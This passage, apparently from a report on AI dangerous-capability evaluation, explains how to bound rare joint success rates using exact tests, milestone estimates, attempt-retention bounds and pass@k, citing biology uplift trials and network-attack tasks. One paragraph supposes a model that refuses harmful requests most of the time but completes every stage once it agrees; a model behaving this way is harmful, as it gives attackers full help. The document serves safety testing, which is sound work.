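Fisher's exact test is a standard check for small counts like these. It takes the total of two successes as given and calculates how likely each split between the conditions would be by chance. The 40 runs form 780 possible pairs, and in 190 of them both runs belong to the joint condition, so the probability of that split is 24%. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme split in which both successes fall in the other condition, which gives a p-value of 0.49.

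| Joint successes, against none | Two-sided p, 20 runs in each condition | Two-sided p, 100 runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

With 20 runs in each condition and no successes in one of them, the other needs at least five successes for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. A one-sided test also requires five, because four against none gives 0.053. Increasing to 100 runs in each condition doesn't help unless the extra runs produce more successes. If the conditions don't differ and have equal numbers of runs, each success is about equally likely to occur in either one. The chance that all five occur in the same condition is then about 6%, roughly the chance that five coin tosses all match.

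Evaluators can get stronger evidence by adding runs only to the comparison condition. Two successes in 20 joint runs against none in 100 comparison runs gives a p-value of 0.027, because if the condition made no difference, at least one of the two successes would probably have been among the 100. The extra runs are often affordable, since a condition that blocks or supplies a capability may be cheaper to run. Like the exact bound, the p-value is valid only if the runs are independent.

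A test with 20 runs in each condition will usually miss a real difference. If the true joint rate were 10% and the comparison condition could never succeed, the evaluators would see five or more successes only 4% of the time.

A significant result would show that the blocked capability matters for the task. Evaluators would need to compare all four conditions (both capabilities, each one alone, and neither) to show an interaction, meaning that the two capabilities achieve more together than their separate effects predict. Several of those conditions may have no successes.

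*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI helps people to do harm by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense when the true success rate without AI is zero. But an observed rate of zero does not establish that, because one success with AI and none without it also gives an infinite ratio, and the p-value for that difference is 1.

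Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend safeguards that would prevent most of these mistakes. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% would take about 520 runs in each condition, according to the sample-size formula that Walter and Belo use. If a result is not significant, Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits chosen in advance, rather than claim there is no difference.

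### Why an empty cell breaks the odds ratio

The odds ratio compares two conditions by dividing the odds of success in one by the odds in the other. With two successes in 20 against none in 20, the odds are 2/18 and 0/20, so the ratio divides by zero and is infinite. If neither condition has any successes, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

Logistic regression has the same problem, which statisticians call separation. The software looks for the coefficient that makes the observed results most likely, but when one condition has no successes, a more extreme coefficient always fits slightly better. There is therefore no best value, and the software stops at a large, arbitrary one with an enormous standard error.

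Separation often arises by chance in small samples. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on trials that compare drug doses, simulated trials in which the drug had no effect. Complete separation occurred in 18% of trials with 49 participants, 3.4% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) found that rare successes alone can cause similar instability, for example in samples of 100 with a true success rate of 1%.

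Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, excludes tables with empty cells when measuring how far the estimated odds ratio overshoots the true one, on the grounds that such tables are very rare in practice. Excluding them is reasonable for the common outcomes in Liu's examples but would be a poor rule for joint successes, because at a true rate of 3%, 54% of samples of 20 runs contain none.

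### What each correction adds

The oldest remedy is to add 0.5 to every cell of the table. Two successes and 18 failures become 2.5 and 18.5, and no successes and 20 failures become 0.5 and 20.5. The odds ratio is then 5.5 instead of infinite, but it depends heavily on the number added. Adding 0.1 would give 23, and adding 1 would give 3.3.

The correction's influence is even clearer when one group has one success and the other has none. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, a comparison of two drugs, notes that the correction reduces the ratio of the two rates from infinity to 3.0 and warns that this dilutes the effect. But infinity is no better as an estimate. With equal groups, the corrected ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.5 whether each group has 20 runs or 2,000, so the 3.0 comes almost entirely from the correction.

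When neither condition has any successes, the correction can create an apparent difference between them. With 20 runs in one condition and 100 in the other, the corrected odds ratio is 4.9 in favour of the condition with fewer runs. With 20 runs in each, it is 1, which looks like evidence of no effect. Other corrections adjust the added amount to the sizes of the groups. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* applied one of these to an extreme set of drug trials, and including the trials with no events removed a result that had been statistically significant without them.

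Firth's penalised likelihood is a more general version of the same idea. Ordinary logistic regression maximises the likelihood $L(\beta)$, the probability of the observed results given the coefficients β. Firth's method instead maximises

$$L^*(\beta) = L(\beta)\,|I(\beta)|^{1/2}$$

where $I(\beta)$ measures how much information the runs carry about the coefficients. This penalty term is largest when the predicted probabilities are near 50%, so it pulls the estimates away from 0 and 100% and keeps every coefficient finite. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the Jeffreys prior. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, explain that for a simple comparison of two conditions it is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each cell. In the example it therefore gives the same 5.5. Its advantage is that it also works in larger models that adjust for things like task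 difficulty.

Firth's method distorts estimated rates by pulling them towards 50%. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, one group has five events among 100 people and the other has one among five. The method raises the estimated rates from 5% to 5.4% and from 20% to 25%. Puhr and colleagues propose two modifications that bring the average prediction back to the observed proportion. For a condition with no successes in 20 runs, plain Firth estimation gives a rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%, which comes entirely from the penalty. An exact upper bound is a better summary of what those runs show about the rate.

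A weakly informative prior is a more open way of adding outside information. The analyst chooses a distribution for the log odds ratio that makes extreme effects unlikely but possible. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2008) recommends a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero with a scale of 2.5. This gives a 50% probability that the odds ratio is between about 1/12 and 12. In the simplest setting, the paper compares this prior to assuming half an extra success and half an extra failure.

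When one group has no successes, the data put no upper limit on the odds ratio, so the width of the prior largely determines the estimate. The table compares estimates from different methods for two successes in 20 against none in 20. The last three rows use a normal prior centred on no effect and give the most probable value, with the total number of successes fixed at two.

| Method | Estimated odds ratio |
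|---|---|
| No correction | Infinite |
| Add 0.1 to each cell | 23 |
| Add 0.5 to each cell, or Firth's method | 5.5 |
| Add 1 to each cell | 3.3 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 2.0 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 10 | 52 |

Every row uses the same counts, so the results differ only because of the method. The exact 95% interval associated with Fisher's test needs no correction and runs from 0.19 to infinity. Even under the largest possible effect, the counts are only about four times as likely as they are under no effect.

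Corrections have still more influence on an interaction, which depends on four conditions. In the earlier example, with 20 runs in each condition, all the joint runs fail, six runs succeed when only A is needed, four succeed when only B is needed, and all 20 succeed when neither is. The log-odds interaction is then undefined, because calculating it means multiplying zero odds by infinite odds. Adding 0.5 to each cell makes the actual joint odds 8.2 times the predicted odds, which looks like a strong positive interaction. On the multiplicative baseline, the same corrected counts give a joint rate 0.35 times the predicted rate, which looks like a negative interaction.

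Neither figure is reliable. The approximate 95% interval for the 8.2 runs from 0.12 to about 550, and the two empty cells, each counted as 0.5, account for nearly 90% of the variance. If the evaluators had run the easiest condition 100 times instead of 20, and every run had succeeded, the 8.2 would have risen to 40, even though the joint condition would still have had no successes.

The default Cauchy prior would make this estimate more moderate, but it also automatically shrinks complex interactions more than simple effects, as the 2008 paper notes. This is sensible when an analyst fits many terms and expects most to be small. But if the safety question is whether the interaction exists, an estimate near zero may mostly reflect the prior. An analyst can check this by repeating the calculation with a much wider prior.

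### A randomised trial with nine completions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work. The eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in a core sequence. Few people in either group did so, so the trial had to compare two small numbers of successes.

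Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided Fisher test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only five people in the internet group finished. At that rate, the researchers estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group would have needed about 13 completions for a statistically significant result. A new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

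The null result rules out a very large benefit under the conditions of the trial. The exact upper bound on the AI group's completion rate is about 12%, well below the planned 40% and the 27% that experts and skilled forecasters predicted in a companion survey. The result doesn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, so it doesn't show that AI had no effect. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

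The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the study after seeing the results. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so evidence from one task informs the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI raises the success rate.

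This suggests that a modest benefit on individual tasks is more likely, but the interval still includes no effect and some harm. The conclusion also depends on how similar the tasks are. A version of the model that estimated each task's effect separately fitted the data almost as well. The pooled estimates were similar across versions, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

For the core sequence, the model's estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group completed it. Nine completions are too few to establish the direction of the effect, so the estimate relies heavily on results from individual tasks, which are much more numerous. It is a reasonable forecast if those results carry over to the sequence, but it doesn't independently test whether they do. The effect on the sequence also can't be calculated by compounding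 the per-task figure, because three 1.42-fold increases would multiply to 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate.

The trial's figures also show how a joint rate can exceed the product of the separate rates without the skills strengthening one another. In the internet group, about 55%, 18% and 12% of people passed the three core tasks. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, or about one person, but five people passed all three. In the AI group, the rates were 69%, 16% and 18%, which multiply to about 2%, or one or two people, but four passed all three. Multiplication predicts between two and three completions across both groups, and the actual nine are too many to attribute to chance.

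Differences between participants can explain much of it. A capable, persistent person is more likely to pass every task, while the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions had less chance of passing each one. Participants also had to succeed at one of the tasks before they could attempt another. The planners had allowed for some of this by assuming a correlation between two of the tasks, which raised their prediction for the internet group from 13% to 18.8%. AI runs can differ in the same way, as in the earlier example where only half found a good approach.

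## Can tests of the separate stages bound the joint rate?

Joint runs are expensive and nearly all of them fail, so evaluators often test the parts of a task separately, in shorter tests that succeed more often. But to bound the joint rate from these results, they have to assume how the success rates on the parts combine. With forty failed tests, the choice of assumption can change the bound from about one in 11 to one in 16,600.

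### What separate rates imply without assumptions

Suppose a task needs capabilities A and B, and in the same set of runs a model succeeds at A 30% of the time and at B 20% of the time. It can't succeed at both more often than it succeeds at B, so the joint rate is at most 20%. The joint rate could also be zero, because the successes at A and B might fall in entirely different runs. If the rates were 90% and 80%, the joint rate would be at least 70%, because A would fail in 10% of runs and B in 20%, so at most 30% of runs would contain a failure.

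These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For m parts with success rates $p_1$ to $p_m$, they are:

$$\max\left(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_m - (m-1)\right) \;\le\; p_{\text{joint}} \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_m)$$

These bounds hold no matter how strongly the parts depend on one another, but they are often too wide to be useful. If 32 parts each succeed 95% of the time, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 95%. At 99% each, it must be between 68% and 99%.

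In the internet group of the laboratory trial, about 12% passed the hardest core task, so the Fréchet bounds put the share who passed all three core tasks between 0 and 12%. The actual share was 6.6%, which is within that range. Multiplying the three pass rates greatly underestimates it.

The bounds require evaluators to score all the parts in the same runs, or at least in runs of the same kind. Suppose the model completes A in 30% of runs, but completes B only 20% of the time when evaluators supply A. In a joint run, the model has done A itself and understands its own work, so it might complete B every time it completes A. The joint rate would then be 30%, higher than the 20% measured for B. The 20% doesn't bound the joint rate because supplying A gives the model a starting point that never occurs in joint runs.

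Evaluators who score every part in every run already know which runs were joint successes, so the bounds add nothing to a direct count. The upper bound is more useful when every successful run must pass an early stage that is easy to observe, because evaluators can stop their runs there. A thousand short runs that all fail at that stage would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on its success rate, and therefore on the joint rate. But the bound will be this low only if the stage is very hard. On "The Last Ones", even Mythos Preview's unfinished runs got past the halfway point on average, so tests of the early steps would have produced a high bound.

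### The milestone method

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong proposed the "milestone method", a way to estimate success rates on tasks that models almost never finish. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains how the method works and tests it.

Evaluators begin by dividing the task into milestones, which they assume every successful run must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone they create a prepared state, a starting point that looks as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. They can take this state from a solution written by a person or from an earlier run in which the model got that far. They then run the agent several times from each prepared state, record how often it passes the next milestone, and multiply the results:

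$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

Here $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance of passing the second milestone for an agent that has passed the first. The formula is the ordinary rule for chained stages. The method adds a way for evaluators to test a late stage without waiting for a run to reach it.

Suppose a task has two stages, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so that the joint rate is 1 in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first stage and provide no information about the second. There is a 78% chance that no run succeeds, which would make the estimated joint rate zero. If evaluators instead test each stage separately 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each, and the chance that either stage has none is only about 1%. The variance of the estimated joint rate is about 9.5 times lower than with full runs. The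 total work is roughly the same, since each test covers only part of the task.

Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the estimate from full runs, if evaluators run each milestone as many times as they would have run the whole task. Dividing the task further helps less and less. With the joint rate still at 1 in 400 and 100 runs per stage, going from two equal stages to four cuts the variance by almost two-thirds, but going from eight to sixteen cuts it by only about a fifth.

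The gain is largest when nothing succeeds. The DeepMind team's "Implement paper" task had four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, so each model had forty failures. If these had been forty full runs, the exact upper bound on the joint rate at 97.5% confidence would be 8.8%.

Treating them as tests of four independent stages gives a much smaller upper bound on the joint rate. The probability of forty failures is the product of $(1-p_i)^{10}$ over the four stages, and a set of stage rates is compatible with the record if this probability is at least 2.5%. Among the compatible sets, the joint rate is highest when all four stage rates are 8.8%, which gives 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 0.006% (one in 16,600). The DeepMind team used a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior for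 each milestone and reported an upper limit just below one in 2,700. The two limits have different definitions, but both are more than 200 times lower than the bound from forty full runs.

### Ten tasks with known answers

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks easy enough that they could measure the joint rate directly. The tasks covered programming, file handling, logic and arithmetic, and each stage depended on the result of the one before. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models, made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. The prepared states usually came from randomly chosen runs in which the model had passed the earlier stages.

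The researchers first counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in the right order. This rule makes the method's main assumption true by definition, and the measured rate fell inside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. They then counted any run with a correct final answer as a success, which is closer to what matters when the final result could cause harm. Under this rule, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method underestimated it on all seven.

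Two of the seven gaps could be noise, because the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, and a rate measured from 100 runs can easily be wrong by more than that. Other gaps were much too large to be noise. On a task about quantities of refrigerant, the success rate predicted from the milestones was 56%, but 91% of full runs reached the right answer.

Only one of the ten tasks had a joint rate below 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method works for rare successes, where evaluators most need it. For that task, the rate predicted from its milestones was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. One of the 100 full runs succeeded under the strict rule and three did under the final-answer rule. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 runs would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time, so the strict-rule result is unremarkable, but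 they would produce three or more less than 1% of the time. Testing the method properly at rates this low would take thousands of full runs per task.

The estimates were too low mainly because agents reached the answer by routes the milestones did not include. One agent solved a problem about running speeds using marathons per hour, while the milestones expected kilometres per hour. Many tasks also have stages that an agent can complete in any order, such as fixing several unrelated bugs in a program. An agent that fixes the third bug first would fail the first milestone and still finish the task.

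Agents can skip stages too. In one task, a later stage had twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier stage could still guess correctly one time in twelve. In other cases, a model had in effect passed a milestone, but the grader recorded a failure because the model didn't submit the result or submitted it in the wrong format.

Ignoring other routes to success makes the estimate furthest too low, in relative terms, when the expected route is very unlikely. Suppose the expected route has four stages and 10% of the runs that reach each stage pass it, which gives a joint rate of 0.01%. If 1% of runs find a shortcut that works one time in ten, the shortcut adds 0.1%, ten times as much as the expected route. Evaluators could therefore measure the success rate at every stage perfectly and still miss most of the risk.

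An unrepresentative prepared state can make the estimated joint rate too high or too low. On the rarest task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality work, and later runs that started from this work did badly. When the researchers replaced it with a solution written by a person, the estimated joint rate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. A human-written state may be cleaner than anything the model would produce, or may contain useful hints, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low if the model has more trouble continuing someone else's work than its own. For an upper bound on danger, only an estimate that is too low is a serious problem, but evaluators usually can't tell in advance which error a prepared state will cause.

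These problems are smaller when a task leaves little room for improvisation. Another of the DeepMind team's tasks required the agent to install software, create a Bitcoin wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to see how an agent could reorder or skip these steps. Attacks on large networks leave much more room, because finding a route at all is one of their main difficulties.

### Progress kept or lost after a failure

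A joint success rate describes one run, but someone who wants to cause harm may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examine what a record with no successes implies about a series of attempts. They find that this depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

An attempt here means one try at a single milestone, so an agent that passes the first milestone and fails the second has used two attempts. In the "full reset" case, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. In the "full retention" case, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and has to retry only the one it failed.

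They apply this to the forty failures on "Implement paper" to find the largest number of milestone attempts for which the risk of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. That number is 10 with full retention and at least 169 with full reset.

With full reset, the agent must pass all four milestones in a row. A series of 169 attempts has 166 places where four consecutive successes could begin, and the probability of four successes at any one of them is at most 0.006%. Multiplying gives a total just under 1%. The general bound for B attempts and k milestones is

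$$P(\text{complete}) \le (B-k+1)\; p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$$

This slightly overstates the risk because it treats every attempt as a possible fresh start, when an agent that passes one milestone and fails the next has used two attempts on one failed run. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts by dividing the possible stage rates into more than a million small regions and checking each one. The limit can't go higher under the same rule, because at 186 attempts an agent with a rate of 8.8% at every stage would have a completion risk slightly above 1%.

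With full retention, the four successes don't have to be consecutive. There are 210 ways to choose which four of ten attempts succeed, but only seven in which the four are in a row. An agent with an 8.8% success rate at each stage would complete the task within ten attempts about 0.8% of the time and within eleven about 1.2% of the time, so ten is the most attempts that keep the risk below 1%. Given 169 attempts, the same agent would finish more than 99.9% of the time. The same forty failures can therefore support a 1% risk limit for a series of 169 attempts if the successes must be consecutive, but almost no limit if retention is full.

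The gap widens quickly with more evidence. The table shows how many milestone attempts the record covers when the other settings stay the same.

| Record, with every test a failure | Attempts covered if a failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 5 tests each | 15 | 6 |
| 4 milestones, 10 tests each | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 20 tests each | 2,427 | 19 |
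| 3 milestones, 10 tests each | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones, 10 tests each | 222,455 | 31 |

With four milestones and full reset, doubling the number of tests roughly halves the upper bound on each stage's rate, which lowers the bound on their product about sixteenfold. With full retention, doubling the tests only about doubles the number of attempts covered. To show that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts on a four-milestone task, evaluators would need roughly 1,200 consecutive failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

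The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Dividing a task into six milestones instead of four can let evaluators cover over a thousand times as many attempts under full reset, with only twenty more failed tests. Finer divisions usually make each stage easier, so the model is less likely to fail every test. But if it still does, the stronger bound comes mostly from multiplying more factors, and two halves of a former stage are especially likely to succeed or fail together.

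Many real tasks fall between the two cases. Suppose an agent must pass a stretch of three stages in a row before it can save its progress, and then has one stage left. If each stage has a 1% success rate, the last one takes about 100 attempts and the first three together take about a million. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, the agent would almost certainly pass the last stage if it ever got there, so tests of that stage would hardly affect the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the risk is low, the most efficient plan is to divide nearly all the tests equally among the stages in stretches that are hard to complete within the budget.

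Evaluators therefore need to know how much progress an attacker would keep after a failure outside the test. An agent that has stolen a working password can probably use it again after its next step fails, which is close to full retention. If the failure alerts defenders, who then change the password and remove the intruder, the result is closer to a full reset. Test runs that always begin from scratch can't show which of these an attacker would face.

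### The assumption that the tests don't check

All of these limits assume that in deployment, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing its next milestone is no higher than the rate from the matching prepared state. The agent may remember earlier failures, change its approach or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chance above that rate. The assumption also rules out skipping a milestone or taking another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, because it carries the test results over to deployment, and they say explicitly that the tests do not check it.

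The ten-task experiment gives good reasons to doubt this assumption. Agents took other routes, and one change to the prepared state raised an estimated joint rate more than fortyfold. An agent that learns from its failures would also violate the assumption. If it passes a stage 5% of the time on a first try but 50% of the time after nine failures, ten separate first tries would probably all fail without revealing the later improvement.

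Multiplying the stage rates can understate the joint rate even when the assumption holds on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with a two-stage task in which a single hidden factor determines whether attempts succeed. With probability $r$ the factor is favourable and every attempt succeeds; otherwise every attempt fails. A test of either stage from a fresh start succeeds with probability $r$, so the product of the two rates is $r^2$. But an agent that passes the first stage must have the favourable factor and is certain to pass the second, so the true joint rate is $r$. If $r$ is 10%, the product is 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

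A model's refusals could work this way. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in 90% of conversations but complete every stage once it agrees to help. Evaluators who tested four stages in separate conversations would see a success rate of about 10% at each and calculate a joint rate of 0.01%. In a full run the model would decide only once, so the joint rate would be 10%. The earlier example in which half of all runs find a good approach is a milder version of the same problem.

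For the forty failures, a shared cause removes the whole benefit of multiplying. The record is compatible with a hidden factor that is favourable 8.8% of the time, in which case the joint rate is also 8.8%. Forty failed full runs would have given the same bound, which is too high to support a 1% limit for even a single run.

Full runs offer a partial check. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, recommends reporting how often agents pass a stage in the runs that reached it, alongside the overall success rate. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed bad at reusing a state from earlier in the task, mostly because it had never reached that state.

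Evaluators can compare the second-stage success rate in full runs that reach that stage with the rate in tests that start from the prepared state. If each of two stages has a 10% success rate when tested separately, about five of 50 full runs will reach the second stage. If all five then pass it, the two stages are almost certainly linked, or the prepared state was unrepresentative, because at a constant 10% rate five runs would all pass only once in 100,000 times. Evaluators can't make this comparison if no full run passes the first stage.

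### A bound that allows for shared causes

Engineers who test safety systems have a method that does not assume independence. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, testers ran the final version of the reactor's protection software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails in at most one emergency in 1,000. Sometimes engineers can't test a whole system because only one of its components is available. For such cases, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, work out what tests of the separate components can show if none of them fails.

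Their upper bound on the probability that the system fails is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}$$

where α is the permitted chance of error. To find $N_{\min}$, an analyst lists every combination of component failures that would bring the system down, adds up the tests of the components in each combination, and takes the smallest total. Suppose three components vote and the system fails if any two of them fail. With 100 tests of each component, every pair has 200 tests, so the 95% bound is about 3/200, or 1.5%. The calculation allows for the worst case, in which a single shared fault causes both components of one pair to fail at the same moments and never separately.

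In a dangerous-capability test, the worrying event is an agent's success, so passing a stage takes the place of a component's failure. A chained task requires passing every stage, so there is only one combination to consider, and $N_{\min}$ is the total number of tests. The forty failures then give a bound of 3.7/40, or 9.2%, slightly above the exact bound of 8.8%.

The same result follows from the Fréchet upper bound. If the joint rate is Q, no stage can have a rate below Q. Each stage test therefore fails with probability at most 1 − Q, and forty independent tests all fail with probability at most $(1-Q)^{40}$, which is the probability that forty independent full runs would all fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues accordingly say that this kind of structure gains nothing over testing the whole system. Testing stages separately can still save money, because a failed test of one stage counts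 as much as a failed full run and usually costs less.

This bound needs a weaker assumption about the prepared states than multiplying does. It requires only that the success rate from each prepared state be at least as high as the joint rate. Multiplying requires each rate to be at least as high as the agent's chance of success after every possible history. The shared-cause example meets only the weaker condition. A prepared state that badly handicaps the model could violate both.

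The formula can also account for alternative routes that the evaluators know about. If an attack needs stage A followed by either B or C, and each stage has been tested 20 times without success, both routes have 40 failed tests and the 95% bound is about 7.5%. If all 60 tests are of A instead and all fail, both routes have 60 and the bound falls to 5%. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a general method for finding the best division of tests, and in its worked example the best plan leaves one of five components untested. A route that nobody thought of and that avoids every tested stage has no tests, so the formula's bound for it is 100%.

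Evaluators may think that independence is likely without being sure of it. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, study this situation for a system with two parallel channels. They include the assessor's probability that the link between the channels is "not worse than independence". Suppose two capabilities each have a success rate of at most 10%, and an evaluator is 90% sure that they succeed together no more often than they would if they were independent. The joint rate is at most 1% if the evaluator is right, but could be as high as 10% if not. The overall probability of a joint success is then at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, and more than half of this comes from the 10% chance that the evaluator is wrong.

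### Capabilities that must work at once

When a task requires several capabilities at once, such as moving through a network without setting off alarms, it may have no intermediate stage where a test could start, so evaluators may have no stage rates to multiply.

Evaluators can still test each capability with the other requirement removed, for example by switching off the alarms. If removing a requirement never makes the task harder, the joint rate can't be higher than the lower of these two rates. This is the Fréchet upper bound, and it applies here even though the tests come from different conditions. The assumption is usually reasonable but not guaranteed, because an agent that knows defenders are watching might work more carefully and make fewer mistakes.

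This bound is useful when one of the capabilities is very rare. If the agent fails every one of 200 tests that require only staying hidden, the joint rate is at most about 1.5% at 95% confidence. By the same reasoning as in the shared-cause bound, failing all of 100 hiding tests and 100 moving tests would give the same figure.

More often, each capability works fairly well alone and only the combination is rare. If the separate rates are 30% and 20%, as in the earlier example, no number of separate tests can bring the upper bound on the joint rate below 20%, but 20 joint runs without a success bring it down to 14%. The separate tests also don't show whether successes at moving and at hiding tend to occur in the same runs.

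Evaluators can sometimes divide a long concurrent task by time. They could save the complete state of a run that has made some progress without triggering an alarm, then restart from that point, so that the next part still involves both demands. The chance of success would depend on how the run reached that state, including any traces it left that a defender might find later. A single saved state would therefore be a poor sample of the states that agents reach. Evaluators would need to sample many states, in proportion to how often agents reach them, as splitting methods do.

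## What do pass@k and best-of-n say about a rare success?

If a model completes a task in 1% of runs, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time. This figure is called pass@100. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For a single task with success rate p, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

because the only way to have no success is for all k attempts to fail. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give 95%.

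### Estimating pass@k from a count

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate pass@k. Evaluators make n runs, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The second term is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. With two successes in 20 runs, 24% of the possible groups of ten contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76%.

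Putting the observed rate of 10% straight into the first formula gives 65%, but Chen and colleagues show that estimates made this way are too low on average. This is because an observed rate that is too low by chance raises the estimated failure probability more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. If evaluators make 100 runs to estimate pass@100, the formula gives 100% when any run succeeds and 0% when none does. For a task with a 1% success rate, 63% of such evaluations would report 100% and the rest 0%. If no run succeeds, the estimate is 0% for every k up to n. The formula is undefined for larger k.

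The runs also have to be separate attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a mistake in which evaluators treat the test cases for a single program as n separate attempts.

### What n failures say about the next k attempts

Pass@k rises with the success rate, so evaluators can put the exact 95% bound after n failures, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, into the formula for pass@k and get an upper bound on that too:

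$$\text{pass@}k \le 1 - 0.05^{k/n}$$

The bound depends only on the ratio of future attempts to failed tests.

| Future attempts for every 100 failed tests | 95% upper bound on at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

After n failures, the upper bound on the chance of success in another n attempts is therefore still 95%, whether n is ten or ten thousand. These failures are reassuring only if an attacker will make far fewer attempts than the evaluators did.

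To show that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is no more than 50%, evaluators need 433 straight failures. They need 2,844 to show that it is no more than 10%, and about 29,800 to show that it is no more than 1%. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each run on its simulated networks, so 29,800 runs using the full allowance would take about three trillion tokens.

*REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain from questions they can't answer, labels a question as beyond a model when every sampled answer is wrong. It calculates that 16 wrong answers out of 16 put the success rate below 13.4% with 90% confidence. That may be good enough for deciding when a model should abstain, though the paper notes that the label doesn't mark the model's true limit. It would be very weak evidence that an attacker would fail, because at a success rate of 13.4%, at least one of a hundred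 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The 95% bound is the worst case consistent with the record, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and sees 100 failures would put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at about 50%. With the Jeffreys prior the figure is 29%, and someone who already thought the model probably couldn't do the task would give a lower one.

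A single success changes the lower limit on the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts much more than it changes the upper limit. If one of ten runs succeeds, the lower 95% limit on the success rate per run is only 0.5%, but even at that rate, 100 attempts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten runs fail, the lower limit on that chance is zero.

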